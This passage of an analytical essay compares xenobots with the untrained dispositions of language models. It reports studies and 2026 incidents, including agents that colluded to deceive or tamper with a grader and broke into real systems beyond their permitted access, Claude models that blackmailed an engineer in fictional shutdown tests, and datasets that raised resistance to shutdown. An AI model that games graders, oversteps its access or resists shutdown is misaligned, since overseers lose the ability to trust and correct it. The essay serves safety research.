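Anthropic's test of Claude Opus 4's task preferences reduced this problem by letting the model choose between two tasks or do neither. In ratings calculated from these choices, harmful tasks scored far below opting out. Claude preferred tasks that left it free to decide what to do over ones with detailed instructions, and it slightly preferred easy tasks. It had no consistent preference among topics or types of task.

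Claude also showed an aversion to harm when Anthropic let it end conversations with 850 simulated users. It most often left conversations in which users asked for harmful or sexual content or wanted help violating someone's privacy, and it rarely left ones about coding or legal questions. An aversion that appears both in choosing tasks and in ending conversations behaves much more like a goal than the spiritual drift does. But developers train models to refuse harmful requests, so this aversion is not an untargeted disposition. The liking for open-ended tasks is a better candidate, although the evidence for it comes only from Claude's choices between tasks. An obstacle test might make the open-ended task harder to reach, for example by adding extra steps, and check whether Claude still chose it.

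Lopez-Sola and colleagues provide newer evidence on stability, though their surveys asked mostly about beliefs. They gave eight models a questionnaire about whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive, ten times each, and the answers varied little. Telling a model that it was a philosopher or an AI agent did not change its answers. On a second questionnaire, about matters such as human nature and authority, the same short prompts changed many answers. A model told that it was a tax accountant, for instance, was more favourable to hierarchy. A long conversation between copies of a model shifted the answers to both questionnaires.

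This result partly supports each side of the dispute. Asking the same question repeatedly shows that a model answers consistently, but it is a weak test of whether the model would do so from different starting points, because the context hardly changes. When the context does change, some answers stay the same and others change with the role. Even perfectly coherent answers would not establish that the model has a goal, since a film critic can rank a hundred films without contradiction and do nothing to get more of the best kind made.

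### What agents pursued in the incidents of 2026

The most detailed record of what agents, or models that act over many steps, do when something blocks them comes from the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied it in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. About 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Most were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

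The agents were working on cybersecurity exercises, an estimated 30% to 40% of which were impossible to complete in the intended way. Many looked for ways to cheat and soon found ways to produce the right answers without doing the exercises. But they believed an automated grader would check the records of their work and reject these answers, so they tried to deceive or tamper with the grader, which led to the attack.

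The investigators had AI systems label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 wanted information about the grader or access to it, and this was the main motive for around 60. For roughly 30, the main motive was to find solutions or other agents' records. The investigators did not check the labels in detail and say the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

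This behaviour does well on the obstacle test. When one plan failed, agents turned to another, and they divided the work among themselves. The obstacle was imaginary, since OpenAI's grader did not read the records and would have accepted the answers the agents already had. The agents were responding to what they *believed* stood between them and a passing grade, which is hard to explain as a fixed habit. But reinforcement learning rewards answers that satisfy a grader, so trying to satisfy one by any available means looks like an exaggerated form of what training rewarded.

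Their willingness to help one another fits this explanation less well. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own attempt so that others could learn from the result. Many of these volunteers had little time left or thought they had already spoiled their chances, so they had little to lose. But one still had a large budget when it agreed under pressure from other agents. Another abandoned a risky experiment to protect its own chance of success. Helping others was among the motives of 21 of the 100 agents. Training may be responsible here too, since a researcher told the investigators that the agents had learned to collaborate in certain settings, but the investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose.

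Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left a connection open. Anthropic found recklessness and biased reasoning, and no sign of "goals beyond the assigned task". In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 kept treating its surroundings as a simulation. Researchers showed other copies of the model the same evidence one piece at a time, and the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly recognised the evidence as real in only about 1% of its steps.

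The researchers then replayed parts of the incident with changes. When they reminded Mythos 5 which systems it was allowed to use, it stopped at once in 90% of replays. If it had taken three more steps since the reminder, it stopped in only 40%. Some of its persistence was therefore momentum, a tendency to continue whatever it was already doing. When a message stated plainly that a system was real, it gave up that route every time, but in 22% of replays it showed some flexibility by looking for a simulated way to carry out the same plan.

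An earlier incident shows how easily an observer could mistake persistence for determination. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own access to the computer it was meant to investigate. It recognised that the task had become impossible and tried to quit, but the command did not work. It tried to quit seven more times, and between attempts it kept searching and broke into an outsider's system. Like the copies of Claude that drifted into spiritual language, it had no way to leave. A test of persistence should therefore give the model a working way to quit.

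Anthropic found no single cause in training. Milder forms of biased reasoning appeared during reinforcement learning but did not become more common as training continued, so the rewards probably did not favour them directly. Other evidence does point to training. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, none of eight production models attacked, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained in settings that encourage cheating did so in 38% of runs. Mythos 5's training had also left out some exercises that rewarded only accepting failure, an omission Anthropic now considers a mistake.

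These incidents cannot rule out motives unrelated to the agents' training. Investigators examined the incidents because they caused harm, and when Anthropic searched more widely, through about 481 million transcripts, it looked for signs of internet access. A harmless or well-hidden preference would not have turned up. The agents also had demanding tasks that could occupy them for many hours, so they had little opportunity to act on other motives.

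The evidence about motives comes largely from what the models wrote while reasoning, which can mislead. Anthropic first reported that Claude had attacked real targets because it believed they were simulated, but later said it should not have relied so heavily on Claude's own statements. Wijk and colleagues warn that the AI system they used for analysis often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was studying.

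We also have little evidence from the stopping test. The Mythos 5 session timed out, the early Opus 4.6 used up its budget, and many of the agents attacking Hugging Face shut down at the same moment, probably because of something outside their control. To find out what such agents do after they succeed, researchers could give them a task they can finish, with time left over and a way to quit.

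## Where the analogy breaks, and what can be predicted

Tests like these show what a model does only after it has been trained. Developers would like to know beforehand, and Levin offers synthetic organisms as a guide to what to expect. Their usefulness as a guide depends on how cells and language models differ in what they inherit, whether they maintain themselves, what changes when they enter a new setting, and whether anyone can alter the history that shaped them.

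### Physical routines and described motives

Evolution kept the abilities in the cell toolkit because they helped bodies survive and reproduce. It also tended to remove routines that killed the organism. A frog whose skin cells dissolved their neighbours would have left no offspring. Pretraining has no such filter because it keeps whatever helps to predict text, and text is full of murderers, swindlers and machines that turn on their makers. When the next line of a thriller is a threat, a model that gave the threat a high probability has a smaller error than one that did not, so training makes the model better at writing threats.

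Frog skin cells in a new arrangement may swim or heal in ways nobody foresaw, but they contain no descriptions of goals to draw on. A language model, by contrast, has learned how jealous colleagues, loyal servants and rebellious computers talk and plan. A disposition that training did not target can therefore appear as a complete motive, with reasons and a strategy, even if no reward ever favoured it.

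The harmlessness of xenobots is no reason to expect AI to be harmless, because their cells never had harmful aims to reuse. Their strangeness also doesn't suggest that AI motives will be strange. The first place to look for a model's motives that training didn't target is among the motives people write about.

A model can represent a motive without having it, just as a crime novelist can describe a murderer's motive without sharing it. Something in the prompt or in later training has to make the model act on that motive. Someone who had read all of a model's training text would still miss some of its dispositions, such as a preference it picked up from lists of numbers that another copy of the model generated.

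### Upkeep

Living cells take in energy and replace their own worn parts. According to the organisational theory, this upkeep gives the parts a purpose. López-Díaz and Gershenson point out that a hammer or a thermostat instead gets its purpose from a designer or user, but they think this difference alone is not enough to separate every organism from every possible machine.

A xenobot closes a wound because living tissue does so by default. A language model has no such default, so the xenobot's repair gives no reason to expect that a model will resist deletion. If a model does resist, it may have learned from stories how a threatened computer behaves, or it may have worked out that it cannot finish its task if it is switched off. A developer could address the first cause by changing the training text and the second by changing the instructions.

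The lack of upkeep can also let rarely used dispositions persist in a model, which is less reassuring. Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell (2021), in *Frontiers in Evolutionary Computation*, summarise a workshop at which the evolutionary biologist Steve Frank suggested that costs are more pervasive in living things than in simulated evolution. A body uses energy to maintain each gene and make each protein, so selection should prune what the body does not need. Another speaker, Mike Lynch, pointed out that in species with small populations, such as mammals, an extra bit of DNA adds too little burden for selection to act on. A xenobot's peculiarities disappear with it when its yolk runs out, but stored weights need no such upkeep. A disposition that appears in one conversation in a million can stay in them unchanged for years, and a company can run thousands of copies of the model at once.

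### An unchanged system in a new setting

A xenobot's cells keep the frog's DNA, so its closest AI counterpart is a model with fixed weights in new circumstances, such as the copies of Claude that Anthropic left to talk to each other. Training models on insecure code or old bird names is more like altering a frog's genes. Those experiments show how the effects of training spread, and xenobots offer no evidence about that.

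*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) examines a case that more closely resembles a xenobot. In fictional tests, Claude 4 models with access to a company's emails sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The paper considers three explanations. The training meant to make Claude behave well might have accidentally rewarded such conduct, bad habits might have spread from training on other tasks, or the safety training might have had a gap, so that Claude fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave.

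They favour the third. Nearly all of Claude's safety training at the time consisted of ordinary chats without tools, whereas the tests let it take actions. On their account, Claude took the unfamiliar prompt for the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as an AI in such a story would. In a variant about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved fairly often when the AI in the scenario was named Claude, and more often when it had another name. This suggests that using the name Claude partly brought out the character its developers had trained.

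Kutasov and colleagues report that further reinforcement learning made their experimental models behave better, and they offer this as evidence against the other explanations. The result counts against the idea that the safety training rewarded blackmail. It is weaker evidence against the idea that habits spread from other tasks, because the further training consisted of harmlessness exercises and left out most of the tasks that might have produced bad habits.

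Skin cells without their neighbours and Claude without its usual chat format both did something that their past had not specifically prepared them for. Claude's developers, however, could add what its training had lacked. They put tool descriptions in some of the training chats, though the tools were irrelevant to the user's request, and misbehaviour in the tests then fell faster during training.

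Fixed weights also make it easier to study how a model behaves in a new setting. As a xenobot's cells adapt, they change which genes they use, and nobody can return them to the state they were in when they left the embryo. A model with fixed weights begins each conversation from the same state. Researchers can put it in the same situation a thousand times and change a single word, as they did with Claude's name.

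### Changing the training and looking again

Developers can remove part of a model's training and train again, whereas biologists can block a hormone or a gene but cannot rerun frog evolution without predators to see what kind of skin results. Anthropic did this with the business-skills training that had helped to make Claude Opus 4.7 less honest. That training had also covered dealing with hostile agents, and Anthropic left all of it out of the next version, Opus 4.8, according to that model's *System Card* (2026).

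Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems in business simulations, then had Opus 4.8 run an imaginary vending-machine business for a year, starting with $500. The company found no clear cases of the bad conduct it had seen in other recent models. But Opus 4.8 fell for more scams and negotiated worse deals. At the highest effort setting, it finished with $2,992, compared with $10,937 for Opus 4.7. The gap was smaller at a lower setting, where Opus 4.8 finished with $5,787 and Opus 4.7 with $7,971.

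The two versions also differ in other ways, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the exercises. The comparison suggests that the same exercises taught Claude both the commercial skill and some of the dishonesty, and that removing them reduced both, but it doesn't show why they made Claude dishonest. Anthropic is now looking for training that improves Claude's business sense without making it dishonest.

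Developers can also compare a model before and after a change without knowing in advance which differences to look for. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) describe a way to automate this in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*. Both versions answer the same prompts on many topics. A language model reads some of the answers and proposes, in a sentence, how the two versions differ. Another model then uses that sentence to guess which version wrote each of a new set of answers. If it guesses correctly more often than chance would explain, the method counts the difference as real.

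To test the method, Pope and colleagues secretly instructed one copy of a Gemini model to adopt each of 36 personas in turn, such as one with a particular opinion or taste. The method identified every persona, on average from 65% of the unrelated topics. They then applied it to changes that people make in practice. When a Llama model had learned to imitate another model's written reasoning, about 108 of 135 proposed differences held up on one collection of prompts. For a narrower change, editing particular facts in a model, about 41 held up.

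The method can miss a disposition that none of the prompts brings out, and it works only after someone has trained the model. It still changes what we can infer from unexpected behaviour. Levin's question about when xenobots acquired their abilities is compelling largely because nobody can inspect or repeat their past. With a language model, the developer can often remove a suspected source of a behaviour and check whether the behaviour disappears. Until someone has tried this, a disposition that looks mysterious is weak evidence for a source outside training.

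Developers can repeat some stages of a model's training much more easily than others. Training a leading model from scratch costs too much for a routine experiment, so researchers usually vary the later stages or work with small models. They also have to notice a disposition before they can look for its source.

### Three forecasts

The three views of unselected behaviour lead to different expectations about the next AI system.

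| View | What to expect | What would favour it |
|---|---|---|
| New systems have motives from neither selection nor design | Motives unrelated to the data or the task | Models with different text, rewards and starting weights share a preference that earned no reward |
| Unselected behaviour reuses what training built | Motives that follow learned associations | Someone names a disposition from the data before training, and it changes when the data change |
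| A goal needs selection or self-maintenance | No lasting motives, unless selection for survival begins among AI systems | Dispositions fade from one setting to the next, except in systems that spread by staying in operation |

Levin predicts that there will be motives of some kind without saying which ones, so his forecast is hard to prove wrong. The shared preference in the table would have to be useless, because rewards could explain a useful one, such as gathering resources. Suppose a dozen unrelated models all made an effort to keep their files in groups of seven. An engineer would look for the cause in the mathematics that the models' networks share. Levin would accept that explanation as support, since he thinks such patterns come from mathematics. To distinguish his view from a general expectation of surprises, his group would have to study simple systems, work out how the patterns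 are ordered, and predict a specific preference in a new model before anyone looked for it.

Researchers have already met part of the condition for the reuse view. When they linked two traits in invented documents and taught a model one of them, the model often showed the other too. But they had created the link themselves, and predicting such effects from data that nobody arranged for the purpose is much harder.

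A supporter can make the third forecast impossible to disprove by how they define a motive. If a motive requires the right kind of past, no observation of today's models could show that they have motives, and the forecast doesn't predict what they will do. Boudry's version avoids this problem because he writes of drives that persist across situations, which researchers can look for.

Researchers could have two populations of simulated agents do routine work in rounds. After each round, they would copy the agents that were still running in the first population and copy agents at random in the second. They would then give both populations an unfamiliar task and announce a shutdown. If Boudry is right, only agents from the first population should resist the shutdown, whatever the task is. If agents from the second resisted just as persistently, he would be wrong. The text used to train both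 populations would have to exclude stories about computers that fight for survival, since the agents might otherwise have learned to resist from those stories.

Millhouse and colleagues report a general method for choosing such experiments, suggested by Josh Bongard, a roboticist who helped create xenobots. A computer would search for the intervention for which rival hypotheses predict the most different outcomes. To learn how a xenobot repairs itself, for example, a researcher could simulate each possible repair process, try cuts at many angles in simulation, and then make the cut for which the outcomes differ most on a real xenobot.

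The same idea applies to Claude's liking for open-ended tasks. Researchers could train a model on text in which contented assistants prefer detailed instructions, without changing the rewards. The liking should weaken or reverse if it comes from associations in text, and stay if it has nothing to do with the data. Under the third view, there is no firm prediction about the effect of the new text, but the liking should give way when the model gets a different role or has to overcome an obstacle. Testing the retrained model in several roles would therefore provide evidence about all three views.

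### Naming a side effect before training

Ye and colleagues have measured how well people can predict dispositions that training did not target. Each of their 6,575 datasets contains about 150 requests and answers, and training on each one raises the rate of at least one of eight behaviours. One dataset gives tips on yellowing houseplants, stripped screws and puppies that chew. When asked for the year, a small model trained on this dataset sometimes answered as if it were in the past, and once said it was around 1892.

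The team showed machine learning researchers 64 of the datasets and asked which of the eight behaviours each would produce. The results cover the 21 participants who passed an attention check. GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model, answered the same questions. Most of the datasets caused several of the behaviours, so the team scored the answers in two ways.

| | Named any behaviour that the data caused | Named the behaviour that the search had aimed for |
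|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 50% | 12.5% |
| Researchers | 63% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86% | 57% |

The researchers did only a little better than chance, although they typically spent more than two minutes on each dataset. About 67% of the datasets made the model more likely to resist shutdown, so someone who always answered "resisting shutdown" would probably have done about as well. GPT-5.6 Sol also relied on that answer, and usually gave it when it missed the intended behaviour.

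That side effect may be less sinister than it sounds. Ye and colleagues think that the small model used to answer questions about its own deletion with stock disclaimers, and that almost any of this training made it more willing to engage with the questions. In one answer that counted as resistance, the model asked whether it could do anything to prevent the loss of its data.

These figures do not show how often ordinary training data surprise people. The team searched for datasets partly *because* they were hard to read correctly. One of its search methods ranked candidates by the score

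*b*^0.8 × *E*^0.2

where *b* is high if the data look natural and language models fail to guess their effect, and *E* is the strength of the effect. Doubling *b* raises the score by about 74%, while doubling *E* raises it by only 15%. A study of lie detection would have the same slant if it recruited liars who had already fooled a panel. The 64 datasets did include easier ones as well as hard ones, but all of them came from this collection. The study establishes that data with hidden side effects exist in large numbers and that a computer can find them. How common they are in a developer's own data is a separate question.

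Many of the effects are also weak. After the training on houseplants and screws, only 6 of 81 answers showed any sign of belonging to the past. Some datasets' effects did not recur when the team repeated the training. In those cases part of the surprise is chance, which even a careful reading of the datasets could not have predicted.

Even so, the effects depend mostly on the data rather than on the particular model. When the team trained five other models on every dataset, 72% of the datasets raised the behaviour in all five. The share was 84% for datasets whose effect three language models had guessed correctly, and 53% for those that all three had missed. The effects that were hardest to predict therefore also varied most with the model being trained.

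### Data that nobody chose for their surprise

*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) sets a test closer to a developer's problem. It has more than 5,000 questions, each about whether training a particular model on a particular dataset will make it clearly more prone to a particular failure. The questions cover 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 failures, such as flattery and deception. Six of the datasets contain sound answers about subjects like astronomy and law. Ten contain a flaw in one narrow field. The other 16 come from two large collections that developers use, with bad examples making up between none and half of the data.

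The team did not choose these datasets for being hard to forecast, although it wrote the ten flawed ones to pass a safety monitor. It measured the failures with multiple-choice questions, and a model's answers to these may not match what it does in open conversation.

Language models did badly when they only read a sample of the data and gave a probability. On a set of questions where the right answer was "yes" half the time, GPT-5.6 Sol was correct in 48.8% of cases, slightly below chance. The same model had scored 86% in the study by Ye and colleagues, but there it was told that every dataset had a side effect and only had to pick one from a list, whereas a developer needs to know whether a given failure will appear at all, which is what these questions tested. Models that forecast the effects of their own training did worse than chance, so a model's prediction of how it would change can't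 replace a test.

Chen and colleagues got better results by dividing up the work. One language model searches the dataset for patterns that might corrupt a model and writes a report. Another reads the report and scores how coherently the data push towards each of the 16 failures. For each failure, a simple formula then combines its score, the highest of the 16 scores, how often that failure appeared in earlier experiments, and how often the model already shows it. The team fitted the formula to weaker models and tested it on five stronger ones, using new datasets.

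The combined forecaster was right 69.7% of the time on the balanced questions. Given one case in which the failure appeared and one in which it did not, it assigned the higher probability to the case with the failure about 80% of the time. Its probabilities were informative but far from sharp, with an average squared error of 0.134, where 0 is perfect. The failure appeared in about 22% of all test cases, so answering "22%" every time would have scored 0.22 × 0.78, or about 0.17.

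The formula relies almost entirely on the highest of the 16 scores, whichever failure it belongs to, so it predicts whether training will make a model worse much better than it predicts how the model will get worse. This is roughly what the persona selection model predicts, since under that model bad traits come together. As in the result from Ye and colleagues, the choice of dataset mattered more than the choice of model.

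Both studies therefore support the forecast that motives follow learned associations, but they could hardly have supported Levin's. The researchers looked only for behaviours they had listed beforehand, and a preference unrelated to the data would not have been on the list. The open-ended comparison by Pope and colleagues is better suited to finding such a preference.

Forecasts of this quality already have some practical use. Chen and colleagues used their scores to remove suspicious examples from UltraChat, one of the two real collections. Models trained on the remaining examples usually did better on the multiple-choice questions but showed little advantage in longer simulated conversations.

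### Training that spreads as intended

Developers also want some effects of training to spread. Kutasov and colleagues tried several ways to stop the blackmail and measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in fictional dilemmas about blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Further training | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaves well | 15% |
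| Similar dilemmas in which it also reasons about its values | About 3% |
| Nearly three times as much of the same | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | About 1% |

The last kind of training looked least like the tests, since the user had the dilemma and the assistant only gave advice. It needed about 1/28 as much text as the large set of similar dilemmas, and the resulting model also did best on a broader audit. Training on close copies of a test can make the test results misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved far more often than the later Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. Its low score on the test showed that it had learned the examples, but was little evidence of how it would behave elsewhere.

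Most of the improvement came from one step in preparing the advice, in which Claude rewrote each answer to agree more closely with its constitution, a document in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should act and why. Without the rewriting, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%. Both versions of the data consisted of thoughtful advice on hard questions, and a person comparing them might not have guessed that the rewritten version would nearly eliminate the misbehaviour while the original would barely reduce it.

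In another experiment, training a model on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs lowered its rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. Kutasov and colleagues had given reasons in advance to expect an improvement, mainly that the documents would change what the model had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave. In a related experiment, the gains lasted through later reinforcement learning.

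This supports the forecast that motives follow learned associations, but only on the direction of the change, not its size. The team tried many versions of its data, so the best results partly reflect a search among them. It does not fully understand why documents worked better than chats with the same content, and says this limits its ability to predict what the methods will do elsewhere. It also does not expect the methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if the rewards encourage cheating. When OpenAI tried documents about well-behaved AIs, it saw a clear effect only on multiple-choice questions.

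### Predicting a xenobot from its cells

The most successful predictions about xenobots come from simulations of their bodies. Bongard told the 2021 workshop that designs evolved in a computer often behave as predicted when built from living cells. "Often" is imprecise, and it covers only the designs that biologists could build. Some were impossible to make, and turning a design into tissue takes a lot of work.

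These simulations start from the known behavior of cells and predict what a body of a given shape would do. As Bongard acknowledged, the method depends on machinery the cells had already evolved. The comparable task in AI would be to measure how one agent responds to messages and predict what a thousand of them will do together.

People who forecast the side effects of training are trying to do something more ambitious: predict a system's behaviour from its past. For a xenobot, that would mean predicting from the lives of ancestral frogs that a ball of skin would sweep up loose cells. Biologists have explained the sweeping well, but only after seeing it.

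The response to sound is an intermediate case. Researchers could tell from the active inner-ear genes which stimulus to test, but not how the xenobots would respond. AI researchers can use learned representations in much the same way, to decide which trait to test for before it shows in a model's answers.

Nobody seems to have measured how well biologists predict such behaviour, so there is no figure to compare with the 63% for researchers reading training data. A comparable study would describe some cells and their new surroundings to specialists in frog or airway tissue, give them a list of possible behaviours, and record their predictions before showing them any film. A fair test would have to include constructs that do nothing, like about half of the anthrobots.
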